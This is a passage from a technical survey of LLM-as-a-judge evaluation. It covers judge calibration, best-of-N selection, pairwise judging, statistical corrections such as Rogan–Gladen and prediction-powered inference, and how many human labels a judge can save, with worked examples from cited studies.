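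|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 58.1 |
| Shift every score to match the workers' average | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Isotonic regression on the workers' ratings | 10.7 | 39.6 |
| Isotonic regression on accept or reject | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Constant pass rate from the labels, without a judge | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first isotonic regression replaces each judge score with the average rating that workers gave to responses with that score. This nearly eliminated the average error for every judge but left a typical error of 10.7 points in the pass rate. Suppose workers give a 9 to 60% of the responses that a judge scores at 5, and a 3 to the other 40%. The corrected score is the average of these ratings, 6.6, so all these responses fail, even though the workers would have accepted 60% of them.

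The problem is severe here because the corrected scores hardly vary. Even for the best judge, they explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so their standard deviation was about √0.085 × 1.94 = 0.57 points, against 1.94 for the workers' ratings. Nearly all the corrected scores are close to 7, so small differences decide whether a large group of responses passes or fails.

The second isotonic regression uses the workers' verdicts, coded as 1 if the worker gave the response at least a 7 and 0 otherwise. It estimates the probability of a 1 at each judge score. In the example, that probability is 0.6. The estimated pass rate is the average of these probabilities, with no threshold on the corrected scores. For every judge, this estimate was within 0.1 points of the workers' pass rate.

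The last row of the table shows that the judges contribute little to this result, since reporting the pass rate in the labelled sample without using a judge does just as well. Isotonic regression always reproduces the average of the labels it learns from, so a small overall error is almost guaranteed when the new responses resemble the labelled ones. Lyu and Thompson also tried combining judge scores with a smaller sample of worker ratings, using a method explained in the next section, and gained very little precision.

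### Choosing a judge by the quantity that matters

People often pick the judge that ranks answers best and then use it to report a pass rate. To evaluate this practice, Lyu and Thompson repeatedly split the test tasks in half, using one half to pick a configuration and the other to measure its error.

Picking the judge by pair accuracy gave an average error of 10.5 percentage points in the pass rate. Picking by the error in the pass rate itself reduced this to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only 0.018. Picking the judge with the smallest average error gave the worst result, 17.3 points, because it selected GPT-OSS every time.

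Improving a judge's ordering of responses within each task can worsen its comparisons between tasks. When the trained Qwen model scored responses as a list, with examples in the prompt, instead of one at a time, its pair accuracy rose from 0.596 to 0.658. But the correlation between its average score for each task and the workers' average fell from 0.215 to 0.096. The correlation fell by a similar amount on a second set of tasks and workers, as Lyu and Thompson had predicted.

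A likely reason is that the listwise scores had become close to a ranking. If a judge gives the best of five responses an 8 and the worst a 4 on every task, its average score is the same whether the responses are excellent or poor. The fall was clear only in the Qwen models trained on ratings, and the switch also changed the prompt in other ways, so this result is not evidence that listwise judging generally has this effect.

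### One rating per answer

The study's main weakness is that only one worker rated each response. Suppose 70% of qualified workers would accept a response. A judge that accepts it agrees with a randomly chosen worker 70% of the time, and no judge can do better. Without a second rating, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the judge and how much from differences between workers, so the low figure of 8.5% may be due as much to the workers as to the judges.

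Disagreement between workers has less effect on the average error. If their ratings are as likely to be too high as too low, the rating errors nearly cancel over 4,501 responses and can't explain Claude Opus 4.7's average gap of 3.23 points. They also can't explain why pass rates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, because nearly all the judges scored the same responses.

The pass rate of 61.1% estimates how often a single worker accepts a response, which could differ from the share of responses that a large panel would accept. For example, if half of all workers would give a response a 6 and the other half an 8, the average is 7 and a large panel would accept the response, but a single worker would accept it only half the time.

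The averages for whole occupations are especially noisy, partly because each occupation has few tasks. Lyu and Thompson split the raters in each occupation at random into two halves, and the averages from the two halves had a median correlation of only 0.049. A standard formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts this into a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages. Under the usual assumptions about rating errors, even a perfect judge would have a correlation of only about √0.093 = 0.30 with these averages.

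More ratings would not show whether the workers are right, because a harsh judge may catch mistakes that workers miss in fluent responses. The study measures agreement with the people who might use the responses, so it can't show whether Claude Opus 4.7 was too strict or the workers were too lenient.

### Picking the best of four answers

A user who only wants the best answer to each question doesn't need an accurate pass rate. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, the source of the earlier test on 490 pairs, Eddie Landesberg tested how well a judge picks the best answer, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama 3.3 70B and one from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Each answer had a judge's score and a stored reference score, so Landesberg could see which answer the judge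 would have picked and how good it was.

The correlation between the two scores over all 20,000 answers was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. But two scores can correlate simply because both are high on some prompts and low on others. To separate this effect, Landesberg split each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. The correlation between the deviations was only 0.27.

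Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is then

r = r_between × √(0.74 × 0.81) + r_within × √(0.26 × 0.19).

With r_within = 0.27, the second term is 0.06. So about 0.41 of the 0.47 comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers, which doesn't help anyone choose between four answers to the same prompt. For the judge in the earlier example, which scores only the difficulty of the question, the second term is zero.

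The recovery rate measures how much the picks improve:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best answer − random pick),

where each term is an average reference score. Suppose four answers have reference scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. A random pick averages 0.7. If the judge gives its top score to both of the first two answers, the pick between them averages 0.8, and the recovery is 0.1/0.2 = 50%.

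On the 5,000 prompts, the judge's picks achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over random picks. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The possible gain was also small. Landesberg's other results imply average reference scores of about 0.76 for a random pick, 0.78 for the judge's pick and 0.85 for the best answer.

### How much of the loss comes from ties

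The judge could give any whole number from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 of them, and it gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs. In pairs without ties, it agreed with the reference about which answer was better 67.6% of the time. Counting each unresolved tie as half right lowers this to 55.2%, not much better than chance.

Other results in Landesberg's paper suggest that the judge's weak ordering of answers is a larger problem than its coarse scores, which Landesberg calls the main bottleneck. Suppose the judge and reference scores follow bell curves with the same spread, never tie, and have a correlation of ρ within each prompt. An answer whose judge score is s above the prompt's average then has an expected reference score ρs above average. Picking the answer with the highest judge score therefore recovers a fraction ρ of the possible gain. With ρ = 0.27, that would be 27%,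 only six percentage points above the actual figure. Ties may also have lowered ρ, so this calculation could understate their effect.

Two other tests suggest that removing ties helps modestly. In a simulation, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%. In a trial on 500 prompts, averaging five scores for each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy by only three percentage points.

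Recalibration didn't improve the picks either. Landesberg applied isotonic regression to the scores of five other judges, which raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points. The small change in recovery is expected because isotonic regression fits a curve that never goes down, which can change the picks only by creating ties.

The choice of test answers can hide how poorly a judge ranks them. Llama had also written a fifth answer to each prompt, under instructions to be unhelpful. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing between the original four. A test for this use should therefore contain answers as similar in quality as the ones the judge will choose between.

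### What the reference scores were

Landesberg takes the reference scores from an earlier dataset but doesn't say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sources of answers. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, produced that dataset's reference scores, so the 21.0% recovery probably measures agreement with another language model's scores rather than with human ratings.

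There is also some doubt about which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5 at a temperature of 0 as the judge, but Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, and report that GPT-5 didn't offer a temperature of 0. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% when it scored answers one at a time. Recovery was much lower on the main dataset, possibly because those scores came from GPT-4.1-nano.

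Five other judges scored a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Every judge's overall correlation was higher than its correlation within prompts, so this pattern isn't specific to the first judge. GPT-5.2 did best by far, but if the reference scores came from GPT-5, part of its lead may be due to the similarity between the two models.

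These doubts do not apply to a test with objective labels. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, marked right or wrong, the correlation between the judge's scores and correctness was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. The gap between the two correlations was smaller here because only 30% of the variance in correctness was between problems. The recovery was 30%, so the judge was still far from always picking a right answer when one was available.

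### Pairwise against pointwise judging

Asking a judge which of two answers is better makes it choose in many cases where separate scores would tie. Landesberg compared this pairwise method with separate, or pointwise, scoring on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the pointwise scores were tied but the reference scores weren't. The pairwise judge chose an answer in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time.

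The 61.2% figure is too high for choices between similar answers, since 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. Both methods judged the same pairs, so the bad answers alone don't explain the difference between the methods. The gain was smaller in one test with four answers and disappeared in two others.

| Test | Judge named | Pointwise recovery | Pairwise recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
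| Best of two, 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some pairs, 3,741 prompts | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, all pairs, 100 prompts | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, all pairs, 40 prompts | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the last two tests, the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt. Pairwise judging did worse and used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The judge also saw each pair in only one order, which leaves any position bias uncorrected.

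If GPT-4.1-nano produced the pointwise scores on the main dataset, the first two rows contrast a weak model scoring answers separately with a stronger model comparing them. Some of the apparent benefit of pairwise judging would then come from the stronger model. The last two rows give a more reliable comparison of the methods because the same model clearly used both.

Pairwise judging is therefore worth trying when there are two candidates and the separate scores often tie. With more candidates, the results don't justify running every comparison without first testing on similar answers. Breaking ties with the probability-weighted mean score takes less computation, and it was right on about 70% of tied pairs in earlier experiments.

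### Scientific papers and their reviewers

Some studies include both ratings from several people and a real decision. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), three models reviewed 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A third of the papers were rejected, a third were accepted as posters, and a third were accepted as oral presentations, the most selective category. The table gives the median ratings on a scale from 0 to 10.

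| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Human reviewers (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |

All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none reliably separated oral papers from posters. Gemini also gave higher ratings than the other two models. A 6 was typical of a rejected paper for Gemini, but of an accepted paper for Claude and GPT-5.4. A rule that accepts papers rated 6 or above would be much more lenient with Gemini as the judge.

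The comparison gives the human reviewers two advantages. Their ratings helped determine the decisions, so some agreement was inevitable. Each paper's human rating is also an average over several reviewers, while each model gave only one rating. Averaging reduces the effect of individual errors and allows finer distinctions, such as between 5.33 and 6.5. A fairer test would compare one human review with one model review, or average several of each.

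### Conclusions that survived a change of judge

Judge scores that are too high or too low overall do less harm when the conclusion is about a difference between systems. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) studied how much accuracy language models lose on financial questions after being compressed to make them cheaper to run, and whether guiding the compression with financial texts reduces the loss. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged whether the models' free-form answers matched the known answers.

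When the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers instead, scores rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, but every statistically significant difference between the texts used to guide compression remained significant and kept its direction. The increases were unequal, so the judges' errors didn't cancel exactly. The conclusions probably held because many of the differences were large. For example, one kind of compression lowered accuracy on numerical questions by more than 40 points. Because the increases varied by as much as 11 points, a difference of a few points could have changed direction.

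Ye and colleagues also checked both judges against a person. The judges agreed with each other on 91.6% of 3,000 answers. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 answers on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed, without seeing the judges' verdicts. After weighting for how common each group was, DeepSeek agreed with the researcher on 91.4% of answers and Claude on 90.0%.

When the judges disagreed, the person sided with DeepSeek about 60% of the time. These figures imply that the person also rejected about 6% of the verdicts the judges agreed on. Comparing the judges only with each other would not have revealed these cases. The person could also be wrong, and a second person's labels would have shown how often people disagree on the same answers.

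### Testing whether a model can replace a human rater

It is reasonable to test whether a judge agrees with a group of human raters as well as one of its members does. Requiring the judge to match every human label is too strict if the raters disagree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of this agreement that needs at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

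Their main summary measure is the average advantage probability, the probability that the model's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's. A label can count as better if, for example, it is closer to the majority view. A simple way to calculate this probability is to set one rater aside and compare that rater's labels and the model's with the other raters' labels.

Suppose four people and a model judge whether an answer is acceptable. The first and last people say no, while the other two and the model say yes. The model agrees with two of the last three people and the first person agrees with one, so the model scores 1 for this comparison. It would also score 1 for a tie, and 0 if it agreed with fewer people than the first person did. The probability is the average of these scores over every rater and every item.

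Because ties count in the model's favour, an advantage probability above 0.5 doesn't show that the model is better than a person. Suppose the model ties with a rater on 80% of items, does better on 8% and worse on 12%. The model's advantage probability is 0.88, but the rater's, calculated the same way, is 0.92, so the rater is slightly better. To judge which is better, we need to compare the two figures and allow for chance.

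Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Because each dataset gave the models many chances to pass, a user who wants to rely on one judge needs a result for that judge on that task. Including examples in the prompt generally helped, but asking for written reasoning or combining several models didn't bring similar gains.

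A judge can do well on this measure and still give the wrong pass rate. Suppose the majority of raters would accept 60% of the answers, and each rater disagrees with the majority on 10% of all the answers, accepting half of those and rejecting the other half. Each rater then has a pass rate of 60%. If a judge also disagrees with the majority on 10% of the answers but accepts all of those, it agrees with the majority as often as each rater does, yet its pass rate is 70%.

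*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the original test's requirement that the same people rate every item, which is impractical for large projects. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each item, then replaces one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if agreement within these mixed panels isn't meaningfully lower than within all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. On real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

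Both tests need several human labels for each item, so neither would work on the worker survey that Lyu and Thompson used. A team planning a new comparison could collect a second and third rating on about 100 answers to see how much people disagree with each other before attributing mismatches to the judge.

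## Estimating a pass rate from an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so it accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If the true pass rate is θ, the pass rate that the judge reports is on average

p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

| True pass rate | Reported on average |
|---|---|
| 20% | 42% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

The reported rate is too low when the true rate is above 75% and too high when it is below that. At exactly 75%, the good answers that the judge rejects and the bad ones it accepts each make up 7.5% of all answers, so they cancel. Judging more answers doesn't remove the bias. With a million answers and a true rate of 60%, the reported rate would be almost exactly 66%.

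### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Anyone who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation. A reported 66% becomes (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6 = 60%. For a sensitivity of q₁ and a specificity of q₀, the formula is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The correction adjusts only the overall pass rate, so it can't be used to decide which individual verdicts to trust.

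The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad answers equally often. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. With a J of 0.6, an error of one percentage point in p becomes an error of 1.7 points in the estimate. A reported pass rate of 27% can even become an estimate of −5%, which Lee and colleagues replace with 0%.

### Counting both sources of uncertainty

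In practice, the error rates come from a limited number of answers that people have labelled. If the judge reads n new answers, and people have labelled m₁ other answers good and m₀ bad, the variance of the corrected pass rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J².

The first term comes from the new answers and the other two from the labelled ones. Suppose the judge accepts 660 of 1,000 new answers, and its error rates are estimated from 100 good and 100 bad labelled answers. The three terms are 0.00022, 0.00034 and 0.00032, which gives a 95% margin of error of 9.7 points around the estimate of 60%. Judging an unlimited number of new answers would reduce the margin only to 8.4 points. The usual margin for 660 out of 1,000 is 2.9 points, so an uncorrected report would give a range of 63% to 69% and miss the true rate.

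Lee and colleagues adjust the formula for small samples, mainly by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each labelled group. They simulated this judge 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates, with 1,000 new answers and 200 labels. Their 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few rates where the bias was small.

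They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between good and bad answers:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)].

A pilot with about ten labels of each kind gives first estimates of q₀ and q₁. If the true pass rate is 10%, this judge passes 36% of answers, and the rule assigns 151 of 200 labels to bad answers and 49 to good ones. With unlimited new answers, this split gives a margin of error of 11.1 points, compared with 13.5 for an equal split.

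The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows which answers are good until a person has labelled them. If the true pass rate is 10%, someone would have to label about 490 randomly chosen answers to find 49 good ones. The rule is more useful when testers can choose answers by their correctness, for instance by writing wrong answers to questions with known solutions. But invented mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the measured specificity too high.

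### When the labels alone do better

If people label a random sample of the new answers, the share they accept is an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. With 200 such labels and a true rate of 60%, the margin of error is 6.8 points. Using the same 200 labels for the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a margin of 8.6 points, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and does not use the share of labelled answers that people accepted.

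A better judge can reverse this result. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to beat the labels alone at even one pass rate. When both are 90%, the correction beats the labels alone for true pass rates between 17% and 83%.

Lee and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash as judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, an early open model. None of them met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

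The correction is therefore most useful for reusing old labels. A team that has already measured a judge's error rates can apply them to a new set of answers without new labels, provided the error rates stay the same.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) instead takes the judge's average score on the unlabelled answers and adds the average error (label minus score) on the labelled ones. Suppose a judge accepts 66% of a large set of answers. In a random sample of 200 from the same set, people accept 62% and the judge accepts 67%. The average error is −5 points, so the estimate is 61%.

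A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = labelled pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled answers − judge's rate on labelled answers).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The value that minimizes the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the labels. In the example it is about 0.64, so the estimate is 62 + 0.64 × (66 − 67) = 61.4%. The judge passed a slightly higher share of the 200 labelled answers (67%) than of the full set (66%), so the method lowers the labelled pass rate a little.

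The next table compares the methods for this judge at a true pass rate of 60%, with 200 randomly chosen labels and unlimited verdicts. The last column gives the number of labels that would achieve the same precision without a judge.

| Method | 95% margin of error | Equivalent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 6.8 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.6 points | 125 |
| PPI | 5.8 points | 272 |
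| PPI++ | 5.3 points | 325 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve from the same data. The gap between Rogan–Gladen and the PPI methods is greatest for weak judges. In simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

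Their results on real data are less encouraging about using a judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena comparisons for each of three pairs of models, and the methods used human labels for 10% of them. The average 90% interval was 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 for PPI and 27 to 30 for PPI++. But those 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges were too weak to help, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

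### Which assumption is safer

PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample from the same mix as the unlabelled ones, whereas Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. The odds correction for a new base rate relies on the same label-shift assumption, but for scores instead of verdicts.

Suppose the labels come from an older model with a pass rate of 40%, and the new model's true rate is 60%. The judge accepts 54% of the old answers, so it overstates the old model's pass rate by 14 points. It accepts 66% of the new answers, and PPI subtracts the same 14 points to get 52%. PPI++ relies even more on the old labels and gives about 47%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 60%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated labelled sets with pass rates from 25% to 75% and a true rate of 50%.

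So PPI is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the new answers. Rogan–Gladen is an option when only old labels are available, but its estimate depends on an assumption that no one can test with those labels.

### An applied case from Amazon

Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, used PPI to help decide whether to launch a change to an Amazon shopping application in India. Many customers mix Hindi and English in their searches, and the change used a language model to rewrite these searches in standard English. They wanted to estimate what share of the first four search results were relevant. PPI needs one score per search, but the judge assesses one product at a time, so they combined its four probabilities into an expected share of relevant results.

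They first tested the method on public data with known labels. With 30 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about what 48 labelled searches would give without the judgments. The size of this gain is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 4.45 for the same set-up, which would mean no gain. With only 300 unlabelled searches the standard error was 3.45, so having the model judge tens of thousands more brought no benefit.

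For the launch, experts labelled 100 searches in about two hours, and the judge evaluated about 8,400 more. The team compared two versions of the rewriting prompt, the second of which also preserved Indian terms such as "kurti". Under a strict definition of relevance, the PPI estimate was 0.9 points higher for the first version. In a live experiment, the first version raised daily sales by 4.07% and the second by 1.74%.

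This is weak evidence that the method can predict which version is better, though Divekar and Majumder take it as confirmation. A difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance with 100 labelled searches, and under a looser definition of relevance the second version was ahead by 0.1 points. Elsewhere, they write that the second version had at first looked better offline. The estimates are stronger evidence that rewriting searches helps, since both versions gained 4 to 5 points over the existing system under either definition.

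### Why a judge can at most halve the labels

The number of labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with yes-or-no verdicts can multiply the effective number of randomly chosen labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). This limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and the labels. For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.385, so the factor is 1.63 and 200 labels are equivalent to the 325 in the table. The formula also explains why Lyu and Thompson gained so little precision from judges whose scores correlated weakly with workers' ratings.

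Their main result is that the factor is at most 2 if the judge's verdicts match the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are right. Such a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it reads.

For example, suppose a model gets 90% of its answers correct and the judge's verdicts are correct at most 90% of the time. Without the judge, the best forecast is that each answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct. This forecast's average squared error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is also the variance that determines how many labels are needed.

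The forecast can also use the judge's verdict. Let r be the share of good answers among those with the same verdict. Forecasting r for each of these answers gives an average squared error of r(1 − r). Guessing each label at random, choosing "good" with probability r, gives a wrong label with probability 2r(1 − r), which is twice as large.

But any way of guessing labels from the verdicts is wrong at least 10% of the time. Trusting the judge is wrong at least 10% of the time, and calling every answer good is wrong exactly 10% of the time. Reversing the verdicts or calling every answer bad is worse, and a random guess can't beat the best of these rules. The average squared error is therefore at least 0.05, so at least 5/9 of the original variance remains and the factor is at most 9/5 = 1.8. For a model with a pass rate of b, the limit is 2b by the same argument, which is never more than 2.

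A judge can reach this limit, but most fall short. Given 1,000 answers, 900 of them good, a judge would have to reject all 100 bad answers and only 100 good ones to reach it. That judge is right 90% of the time. A judge that accepts everything is also right 90% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information and save no labels.

The limit is looser when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the factor can be as high as 4. A judge can make fewer mistakes when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when a strong model judges a weak one. Dorner and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges on MMLU. The factor exceeded 2 only when these models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below 2 even when the judge was stronger than the model under test.

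### Borrowed error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction can give a badly wrong estimate when the judge's error rates change. Suppose the old specificity was 0.7, but the new bad answers are easier to spot, so the specificity is now 0.8. If the sensitivity is still 0.9 and the true pass rate is 60%, the judge accepts 62% of the answers. A correction that still uses 0.7 gives (0.62 − 0.3)/0.6 = 53%. The table also shows the opposite case, in which the new mistakes are harder to spot.

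| Specificity on new answers | Judge reports | Corrected using 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 70% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 66% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 53% |

In the last row, the correction makes the estimate worse, since the reported 62% was only two points from the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a general formula for the error:

error = [θ × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (change in specificity)] / old J.

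Here the error is −0.4 × 0.1/0.6, or −6.7 points. A confidence interval doesn't account for it, and adding more old labels only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Checking whether the specificity has changed requires new labels. Measuring it to within about 8 points takes 100 bad answers, and if the true pass rate is 60%, finding that many means labelling about 250 randomly chosen answers. Those 250 labels alone would give the pass rate to within 6 points. A full check therefore uses up most of the labelling saved by using the judge on a single model, though it may be worthwhile if the same error rates hold for many later models.

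### Error rates that differ between systems

Comparing two systems with one shared pair of error rates is even riskier. The q₀ terms cancel, so the corrected difference is the reported difference divided by J. If J is positive, the correction keeps the same system ahead, and if the judge has the order wrong, it widens the gap in the wrong direction.

Fiedler found a severe case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large judged the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B without seeing their final answers. It accepted 99% of Qwen's good answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its specificity was low for both. The shared correction uses the error rates measured on Qwen. The estimates are medians over resampled data, so the differences don't match exactly.

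| Estimate | Gemma | Qwen | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate | 80.6% | 66.5% | +14.2 | +9 to +20 |

The shared correction gives the wrong winner with high apparent confidence. Using separate error rates avoids this mistake, but the interval is too wide to be useful. PPI++ gives the right winner but overstates the lead, and its interval excludes the true difference. Because PPI++ is unbiased over random samples, the likely cause is an unlucky draw of the third of the questions chosen for labeling.

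Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero, as in biology, is a clear warning against a shared correction. But a shared correction is not justified just because the interval includes zero. The interval included zero in mathematics, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly tied.

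A judge can also penalize a system for being better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers to MMLU as the answer key and simulated better versions of Claude Sonnet by replacing some of its wrong answers with right ones. These versions ranked lower, because a model loses credit whenever it is right and the key is wrong.

Even with separate error rates, correction can harm a ranking by adding noise. Lee and colleagues ranked six models by their win rates on Chatbot Arena, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised the share of trials with exactly the right ranking from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, whose uncorrected ranking was usually right, correction lowered the share from 86% to 46%. With human labels for 40% of the comparisons, correction raised GPT-4.1's share from 61% to 75%.

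### Judges that accept nearly everything

*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports a large gap between the two error rates. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. On average, the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

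With a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.25, the reported pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21θ. A system with a true rate of 60% is reported at 87.6%, and one with a true rate of 90% at 93.9%, so a gap of 30 points shrinks to about 6. Correcting a reported rate multiplies any error in it by almost five. When most feedback is valid, overall accuracy can be high despite this problem. At a true rate of 90%, this judge is right 88.9% of the time, slightly below the 90% it would reach by accepting everything.

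A majority vote reduced the largest error in the estimated pass rate only from 17.6% to 14.8%, because most judges accept most of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four of the fourteen judges objected reduced that error to 2.8%. The right number of objections depends on the judges and the task, so choosing it for a new set of judges or a new task would require labels.

The most accurate method estimated each judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels on the feedback of five models. Its largest error was 1.2%. Like Rogan–Gladen, it assumes that a judge's error rates carry over to a new model, and the evidence for this is limited because people labelled feedback from only six models. Labelling the feedback of five models took about 200 hours, or 40 per model, so the method saves labour only when a team reuses those labels to evaluate further models.

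## Deciding which individual verdicts to trust

Correcting a judge's pass rate does not change its individual verdicts. A team that releases answers one at a time also needs to know how much to trust a particular score, and when to ask a person instead of relying on the judge. Several methods use labelled examples to answer these questions.

### Moving scores onto the human scale

Quantile matching replaces each judge score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. Write F_J(j) for the share of answers that the judge scores at j or lower, and F_H for the same share among human ratings. The new score is

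g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)).

In this invented example, a judge and a person have each rated ten answers from 1 to 5.

| Judge's score | Human ratings | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.7 | 5 |

The judge gives its lowest score, 2, to 20% of the answers. The lowest 20% of the human ratings are 3s, so quantile matching changes a 2 to a 3. Likewise, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 4 becomes a 5. Isotonic regression instead uses the average human rating at each judge score, which pulls the scores towards the middle. If only a 5 is good enough, the person accepts 30% of the answers. Quantile matching also gives 30%, but isotonic regression gives 0%.

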